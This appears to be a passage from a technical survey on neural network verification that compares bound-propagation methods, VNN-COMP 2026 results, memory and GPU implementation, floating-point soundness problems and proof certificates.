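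*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2024) applies this to neural networks by dividing the input space into cells and running the network only on each cell's centre. Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledge that the framework describes the average case and isn't safe in the classical sense.

Example A shows why the method can't bound a probability. With two cells, the centres are −0.5 and 0.5, where f is 1 and 1.5. The method estimates the probability of f(x) ≤ 1 as 0.5, but the true value is 0.25. It estimates the probability of f(x) ≤ 0.9 as 0, but the true value is 0.15. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it comes with no error limit or confidence level.

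The experiment uses an MNIST classifier with 887,530 parameters. It divides each image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and makes every block entirely dark or entirely bright, which leaves 65,536 of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. It searches these for patterns, such as a bright top-left corner making the prediction "3" more likely, but the results prove nothing about ordinary digits.

A companion paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), replaces the grid with fitted curves or clusters, but contains only small worked examples. The rule for passing curves through a layer such as 2x + 1 stretches the distribution without lowering it, so a probability density that integrates to 1 would integrate to 2 afterwards. The rule also requires the layer's inverse, which ReLU doesn't have.

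The k-means clustering method represents each cluster by its centre. If x is spread evenly over [−1, 1] and forms one cluster, the centre is 0 and ReLU maps it to 0, although half the inputs give positive outputs. A sound version would have to bound the output over the whole cluster, for example with intervals or linear functions.

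## Choosing a method by tightness and cost

Tighter relaxations usually take more computation, and a verifier can often make better use of that time by splitting the problem. The right method therefore depends on the network, the input set and the time available, as well as on how tight a single bound is.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods on a network with L layers of n neurons each, N neurons in total. The growth rates assume dense layers in which most neurons are unstable, and the memory figures exclude the network's weights. The sizes come from dated tests and are not hard limits.

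*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called Scepter. A network's architecture alone often determines which entries of a coefficient matrix can be nonzero, so Scepter works this out in advance and reuses the resulting program for any weights and inputs. It ran DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any of the older DeepPoly tools completed in the same tests had about 968,000 neurons.

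| Method | What it represents | Time | Memory | Tested size | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a range per neuron | Ln² | n | about two forward passes on any network, Gowal and colleagues 2018 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | shared noise terms | L²n³ | Ln² | 88,500 neurons, Singh and colleagues 2018 | [0.1875, 2.5] | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | a lower and an upper linear function | L²n³ | n² | 13.6 million neurons, Singh and colleagues 2026 | [0, 2.5] | [−2, 3] and [0, 3] |
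| α-CROWN, K steps | the same, with tuned slopes | KL²n³ | up to L²n² | 3.8 million parameters, LeCates and Wu 2026 | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 3] |
| Triangle program | a triangle per unstable neuron | polynomial | Ln² | nine layers of 200, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues 2020 | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 3] |
| Multi-neuron constraints | groups of k neurons | exponential in k | exponential in k | nine layers of 200, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues 2020 | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 2] |
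| Product of layer norms | one constant per network | Ln², once | n | 65,546 neurons, Chiu and colleagues 2026 | [−2.16, 4.16] | [−2.83, 2.83] |
| Semidefinite program | products of pairs of values | N⁶, less with special solvers | N⁴, or N with multipliers | about 10,000 neurons, Chiu and colleagues 2026 | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 2.41] |
| SDP-CROWN | linear bounds valid on a ball | as α-CROWN | as α-CROWN | 65,546 neurons, Chiu and colleagues 2026 | – | [0, 2.41] |
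| Exact splitting | one case per on/off pattern | up to 2ᴺ cases | grows with stored cases | 300 neurons, Ladner and colleagues 2026 | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 2] |

Neuron counts are only a rough guide. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG-16 in 2026, although that network is about 150 times as large as the one in the zonotope row. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, so many neurons may stay stable and the zonotopes may need few noise terms.

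### A partial order

Some methods are provably at least as tight as others. With the same preactivation bounds, the triangle program is at least as tight as α-CROWN. α-CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN if it starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it finds.

Neither zonotopes nor CROWN is always tighter than the other. The zonotope's lower bound is better in both examples, but for a single ReLU with an input in [−2, 1], CROWN's lower bound is the exact 0, while the zonotope's is −0.67. Layer norms give very wide ranges here, but their upper bound on Example B is 2.83, which is tighter than the triangle program's 3. If two methods are both fast, it makes sense to run both and intersect their ranges.

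### A tighter bound or more splits

Suppose we want to prove that g is below 2.2 in Example B. A joint relaxation of the two neurons proves this without splitting the input range. CROWN's first bound is 3, which is too high, but we can halve the range of x₁ wherever the bound is still too high and run CROWN again on each half. On the hardest piece, the bound falls to 2.67, 2.4, 2.22 and finally 2.12. This takes nine CROWN bounds in all, so the joint relaxation saves time only if it takes less than nine times as long as one CROWN bound.

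The same trade-off determined the outcome of Bunel and colleagues' earlier comparison, where the solver with the tightest bounds timed out most often. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of speed alone. They ran the same input-splitting procedure but used either Scepter or the auto_LiRPA library to compute the DeepPoly relaxation. Each problem had a 25-second limit. Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA timed out.

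### VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers of the annual competition run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the designers of each benchmark set its time limits. The points for each problem are the same as in 2025, with a heavy penalty for wrong answers and no bonus for speed. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table gives selected results from Ladner and colleagues.

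| Tool | Main bounding method | Hardware | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting | GPU | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | several, splitting | GPU | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | GPU | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds, splitting | GPU | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | mostly CPU | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
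| Bright | linear bounds, splitting | GPU | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splitting | CPU | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent running mostly on Opus 4.8. The agent wrote most of the code. Vibecheck had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, so we can't tell from its score which relaxation was responsible.

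These scores compare whole programs, and several things besides tightness affect them:

- Tools can't score on benchmarks they don't support. Bright entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points on them. NNV entered 19 and averaged 61, but finished ahead.
- The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and other competitors proposed some too. Developers may also tune their tools to each benchmark.
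- A reported proof isn't always a proof. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples the network's outputs and reports a property as true if the samples give no reason to doubt it. Its developer calls these results unsound, but it still got full marks on two benchmarks.
- Implementations of the same method differ. LeCates and Wu ran α-CROWN in their own program, Luna, and in auto_LiRPA with the same number of steps and learning rate. On the LinearizeNN benchmark, Luna's output ranges were about 10% narrower on average.

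### How far bound propagation gets without splitting

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the problem. It refuted 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many.

The second figure understates what bound propagation can do because it includes eight benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results and α,β-CROWN proved 375 properties. On the other 16, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607, which puts SuperSimple at 34% of α,β-CROWN's total. SuperSimple also proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, whose designers had already removed the problems that plain CROWN can prove. Excluding these benchmarks as well raises the share to 41%.

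Running time also depends on hardware. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, LeCates and Wu found that auto_LiRPA's α-CROWN finished 100 of 200 problems within 300 seconds on a CPU, and all 200 on a GPU. The CPU runs that finished took 137 seconds on average, longer than the 100 seconds the competition allowed.

The benefit of splitting also varies by benchmark. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

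### Relaxations compared on the same networks

A controlled comparison keeps the networks, inputs and radii fixed. In 2019, Salman and colleagues compared relaxations that treat neurons separately in this way, and found that even the tightest left a large gap on most networks. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues compared methods on 14 networks, using Euclidean balls and a limit of 150 seconds per image for methods that split. The table gives the verified accuracy on four of those networks. The affine-image results do not use splitting.

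| Network and training | Layer norms | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Unbroken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, small constant | 29% | 1.5% | 39% | 32.5% | 44% | 50.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, small constant | 77.5% | 0% | 16.5% | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, small constant | 36.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 45% | 47% |
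| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |

β-CROWN, which splits, beat the original SDP-CROWN on only two of the 14 networks. Multiplying layer norms beat β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, but verified nothing on the other five. BICCOS, which adds cutting planes found during the search, improved on β-CROWN by at most 1.5 percentage points. On most of these networks, the treatment of the ball therefore mattered more than splitting.

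The ranking may not carry over to boxes, for which β-CROWN was designed. The comparison also comes from the developers of SDP-CROWN.

### A decision procedure

1. Start as SuperSimple does, with an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. This settled 46% of the competition's regular problems without any splitting. If α-CROWN's bound stops improving well below the smallest margin the attack found, more gradient steps are unlikely to help.

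2. Match the method to the perturbation. Linear bounds suit ℓ∞ boxes. For Euclidean balls, which boxes enclose poorly, use SDP-CROWN if the network has a small Lipschitz constant and the affine-image version otherwise. If SDP-CROWN does little better than α-CROWN, the balls have probably grown too large. If one or two parameters describe the change, split their ranges. That choice was wrong if halving a range barely improves the bound.

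3. Check the architecture. ReLU image classifiers suit splitting on neurons, because they have too many inputs to split. Curved activations and products need a verifier that can split them at other points than zero, and attention needs one that bounds softmax as a whole. On recurrent networks, try intervals or a forward linear pass first, since every time step adds layers for CROWN to go back through. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), one CROWN bound for a GRU, a common recurrent network, took 8.4 minutes on a CPU at dimension 128. On Mamba, a newer recurrent design, it didn't finish within 15 minutes. If the interval widths grow at every step, intervals were the wrong choice. If the verifier doesn't support an operation, rewrite the network and compare its outputs with the original's.

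4. Use full backward passes as long as they fit in memory. Beyond that, stop the passes early or use intervals for the intermediate bounds. A sharp rise in the number of unstable neurons means that this has lost too much precision. Another option is to divide the network into parts and prove assumptions about the values that pass between them. Duong and colleagues, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, proved nearly seven times as many properties this way as leading verifiers did, in a test with seven networks and 140 properties. If the parts pass separately but the proofs don't connect, the assumptions need refining.

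5. Take the training method into account. If the network was trained with interval bounds, compute those first, because CROWN can be much looser on such networks. If CROWN gives the better bound on a few test inputs, switch. For a network with ordinary or adversarial training, skip intervals except as a quick way to find stable neurons. If they already prove most properties, slower methods aren't needed.

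6. Fit the relaxation to the time limit. With milliseconds per input, use intervals or a single CROWN pass. With minutes, use branch-and-bound. If the program finishes only a few subproblems before the limit, the relaxation is too slow. If it finishes thousands and the worst bound hardly moves, the relaxation is too loose, and multi-neuron constraints or cutting planes are worth trying. On networks with a few hundred neurons, exact splitting or mixed-integer programming may be faster than any of this. A rapidly growing number of cases shows that it isn't.

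Before training, one can also choose an architecture that is easy to bound. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. If the inputs range from l to u, the output lies between Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l), so evaluating both subnetworks at l and u gives a sound range.

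Example A has this form, with Φ₊ = ReLU(2x + 0.5) and Φ₋ = −ReLU(0.5 − x), but the resulting range is [0, 4], the same as from intervals. Other decompositions of the same function can give a narrower range, but Fingerhut and colleagues prove that it can't be narrower than the total amount by which the function rises and falls. In Example A this total is 0.75 + 1.75 = 2.5, while the exact range is 1.75 wide.

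The training method penalises the width of the range and brought it to within 0.5% of this limit. On deep networks, the ranges were narrower than those from zonotopes and CROWN and 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN. They were also orders of magnitude faster to compute than with either CROWN method. The tests covered only simple functions and small dynamical systems. Prediction accuracy usually fell slightly. For a three-layer pendulum model, R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.988, compared with 0.994 for an ordinary network.

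## Running the computation and checking the result

Every step of a backward pass is a matrix operation, which is why graphics processors (GPUs) run it quickly. Put the coefficients of everything to be bounded into one matrix A, with one row per target, and the constants into a vector d. Let the diagonal matrices Dα and Dₛ hold the slopes of the lower lines and of the chords, and let t hold the chords' intercepts, −sᵢlᵢ. A₊ and A₋ are the positive and negative parts of A. For lower bounds, the updates are then

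ReLU layer: d ← d + A₋t, then A ← A₊Dα + A₋Dₛ
affine layer: d ← d + Ab, then A ← AW.

Zhong and colleagues write CROWN in this form. Branch-and-bound adds a third dimension to A, with one slice per subproblem. Each slice has its own slopes, but all share W, so the GPU can process thousands of subproblems in one call.

### Fitting the matrices into memory

Memory usually runs out before time does. A dense coefficient matrix linking two layers of 100,000 neurons has 10 billion entries and takes 40 GB in 32-bit numbers. The lower and upper bounds each need their own matrix, so together they take 80 GB, while a large GPU such as the NVIDIA A40 has 48 GB.

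Convolutional layers offer the biggest saving, because each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer. If each layer has 40 × 40 positions and 64 channels, or 102,400 neurons, a neuron depends on 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 values two 3 × 3 convolutions back. Storing only those coefficients for the whole layer takes 0.66 GB instead of 42 GB. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, uses this structure, and auto_LiRPA has a similar "patches" mode. The saving shrinks as the pass goes further back and the windows grow.

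A program can also leave out the rows for stable neurons. A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, so tighter bounds on its input wouldn't change the later steps. If intervals show that 90% of a layer's neurons are stable, the backward pass needs only the other 10% of the rows, and memory use falls from 40 GB to 4 GB. The rows don't depend on one another, so the program can process them in batches. A batch of 1,000 rows takes 0.4 GB in the example above.

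The remaining option is to use several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two techniques used to train large models and tested them on two GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and multiplies its own part of the weight and coefficient matrices. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. However, to avoid communication between GPUs, the implementation uses intervals for the intermediate bounds inside the split parts. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, this changed the output bounds by less than 10⁻⁷ with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four, and by up to 792 with six. The bounds stayed sound, but those for the six-layer network are probably useless.

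In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and fetches the other half just before using it. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer. Each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices, which limits the memory saving.

Neither figure applies to branch-and-bound with tuned slopes. On a small MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, because every subproblem has its own slopes. Sharding the weights raised peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 MB. Early runs suggested a 27-fold advantage, but the two programs were processing different workloads. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give no running times, so the slowdown from communication is unknown.

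### Four implementations

The table compares four tools, based on their developers' descriptions and, for CORA's operations, on the competition problems it solved.

| Tool | Bounds | Operations | Hardware | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA (Python) | intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN | convolution, pooling, recurrent layers, transformers, many smooth functions | CPU, GPU | 32- or 64-bit, ordinary rounding |
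| Luna (C++) | intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN | affine, convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, addition; sigmoid without tuning | CPU, GPU | floating point, ordinary rounding |
| CORA (MATLAB) | zonotopes | affine, convolution, residual connections, ReLU, sigmoid | CPU, GPU | no stated rounding guarantee |
| PyRAT (Python) | zonotopes | convolution, recurrent layers, transformers, ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | CPU, GPU | outward rounding on CPU only |

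A GPU can be slower than a CPU on small networks. In LeCates and Wu's tests, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds per ACAS Xu problem on a CPU server and 3.9 seconds on a GPU server, while auto_LiRPA averaged 6.2 and 13.1 seconds. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons, so there is little work to run in parallel.

### Choices the algorithm leaves open

Luna shows how much a description of α-CROWN leaves to the programmer, including the order in which to visit the network's operations. At residual connections, Luna waits for the coefficients from both branches, as auto_LiRPA's published algorithm does. If it continued after receiving the first branch's coefficients, it would have to relax the same ReLU twice, which loses precision, or ignore the second branch's coefficients, which is unsound. Luna sends constants, however, along only one branch, because a constant of 1 sent along both would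 count as 2 when the branches meet and could push a lower bound above the true minimum.

Tuning the slopes optimizes only the output bound, so a gradient step may loosen an intermediate bound. Luna therefore keeps the best bound found so far for each neuron. If the best lower bound is −0.1 and new slopes give −0.3, Luna continues with −0.1, which is still valid. But replacing −0.3 with a constant would cut off the gradient, and the slopes could never recover, so Luna computes the gradient as if it had used −0.3.

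When both tools ran the same number of steps on CPUs, Luna's average output ranges were narrower than auto_LiRPA's on five of 11 benchmarks, equal on four, and at most 0.22% wider on two. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems within 300 seconds, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On GPUs, both finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times faster. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences in range width to their design choices, but they didn't test each choice by switching it off separately. The visiting order is unlikely to explain the differences, since auto_LiRPA follows the same rule.

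### How a proof can be wrong

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1. Rounding also affects the verifier's own sums, so a lower bound that should be −0.0000001 may come out positive.

Outward rounding prevents this. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT does this on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding.

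Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested what happens without it. They used nine problems from SAT ReLU, a benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks, so its designer knows every answer in advance. A counterexample must keep one output at or below 0, and any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1 makes that output positive. Counterexamples are therefore isolated points, and a tiny error can rule them out.

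With attacks switched off, α,β-CROWN on a CPU reported proofs for two problems that have counterexamples, and PyRAT's GPU version made the same two mistakes. PyRAT made no mistakes when it rounded outward on a CPU, but it settled only one of the nine problems within the limit of five minutes per problem, while the GPU version answered three. Tsao and Talbot attribute the slowdown to repeated switching of the processor's rounding mode. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on a GPU. It found both counterexamples but timed out on the other seven problems. The test is small and doesn't separate the effect of rounding from that of other possible bugs.

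α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, where it ran attacks first and used a mixed-integer solver. A successful attack can hide an error in the bounds. Mixed-integer solvers round too. On a kinematics problem, Gurobi's solution lay about 10⁻¹⁴ outside the guaranteed range in three of six coordinates.

Researchers have exploited rounding errors in verifiers. Around 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed adversarial images for inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust, and Dániel Zombori and others designed networks with harmful behaviour that a verifier missed.

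Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding perfectly, the deployed network may violate a proved property, because the network rounds too. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is above 0.5, but a device that adds the terms in that order in single precision outputs 0. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a guarantee about the exact values theoretical soundness, and a guarantee about what the deployed network computes practical soundness. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for interval analysis. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Ordinary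 networks don't contain such detectors, so the attack matters most when the network's supplier isn't trusted.

Apart from rounding errors, a relaxation may cut through the function it should enclose, as the line 1.2z does for ReLU in an earlier section. The program may also misread the property. In a three-class problem, robustness fails if class 1 or class 2 overtakes the correct class. A program that reads "and" instead of "or" can report a proof after showing only that the two never both overtake it on the same input. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification format had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, and tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

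### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct if one tool proved the exact property and another refuted the relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers ran it through a specified version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output also met its conditions exactly, the counterexample counted and could show that another tool's proof was wrong. If the output missed them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but the counterexample couldn't be used against a proof. Because the reference run also rounds, the rule makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

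Two benchmarks, SAT ReLU and one from SoundnessBench, test soundness directly. Zhou and colleagues had used SoundnessBench to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Every problem in the 2025 version of the SoundnessBench benchmark had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. The 2026 version has 60 problems and evidently includes true properties, because five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

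The next table gives the number of penalised answers on the regular track. The count combines wrong results with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and many others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
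| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generation) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so Agate's total is weak evidence about its bounds. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA's bounds without a complete search, so its 14 errors may resemble those that Tsao and Talbot found.

The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no penalties. This is only limited evidence that their proofs are correct, because on most benchmarks a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which infers its "proofs" from samples, reported more than 200 of them and was penalised for only two answers. On the cGAN benchmark it got credit for nine proofs, although no other tool proved more than eight.

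On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. We can't tell from the scores whether ACT has a much better method for these networks or a bug.

### A checking routine

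1. Run the network on many inputs and check that every neuron's value lies inside its computed bounds. ACT has a check of this kind built in. Checking hidden layers matters because looseness later on can mask an error there. Include corners of the input set and points from attacks, since random samples miss small violations. If a program reported a lower bound of 0.751 for Example A, only 0.1% of inputs would contradict it, and 100 random samples would miss them all about 90% of the time. Don't treat a bound as wrong merely because intervals are tighter, since that can happen with sound bounds too, as in Example B.

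2. Attack the property, then test the verifier on problems with known counterexamples. Switch its own attacks off for this test, so that the bounds have to give the answer.

3. Repeat the proof with a tool that shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.

4. Recompute the bound in 64-bit arithmetic. If it changes by 10⁻⁵ and the proved margin is 0.1, rounding in the verifier is unlikely to matter. A proof needs outward rounding or exact arithmetic. Then run the deployed network, on its own hardware, on the same test inputs and compare its outputs with those of the verified file.

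5. Ask for a certificate that a simpler program can check. For Example A, the slopes 0.5 and 1 are enough. The checker confirms that both lie between 0 and 1, recomputes the bound of 0.75 in exact fractions, and never has to repeat the search. A branch-and-bound certificate needs such a bound for every final case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require certificates for all proofs.

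A certificate normally reveals the weights. PANDA, the system with the four-point check, uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep them private. The network's owner runs CROWN and publishes commitments, which fix the weights and all intermediate matrices without revealing them. The owner then proves that each matrix step and each relaxation is correct.

For a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took 226 seconds and checking it took 9.6 seconds. With sigmoid activations, the times were 327 and 14 seconds. CROWN itself takes under half a second on these networks, so anyone who is allowed to see the weights can rerun CROWN faster than they can check the proof.

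PANDA's proof also applies to a version of the computation rounded to integers, which were 14 bits long in most tests. This version certified every case that CROWN did, but its bounds differed from CROWN's by an average of 6.3% on a tanh network, and there is no proven limit on this error. A competing system, Azkaban, uses interval analysis to keep the rounding sound, but Zhong and colleagues report that its proofs are much larger and take longer to produce. PANDA's prototype uses simpler versions of the cryptographic protocols that don't yet hide the weights, and the researchers estimate that full secrecy would multiply the proving time by a small constant. Users would still need evidence that the deployed network has the committed weights.
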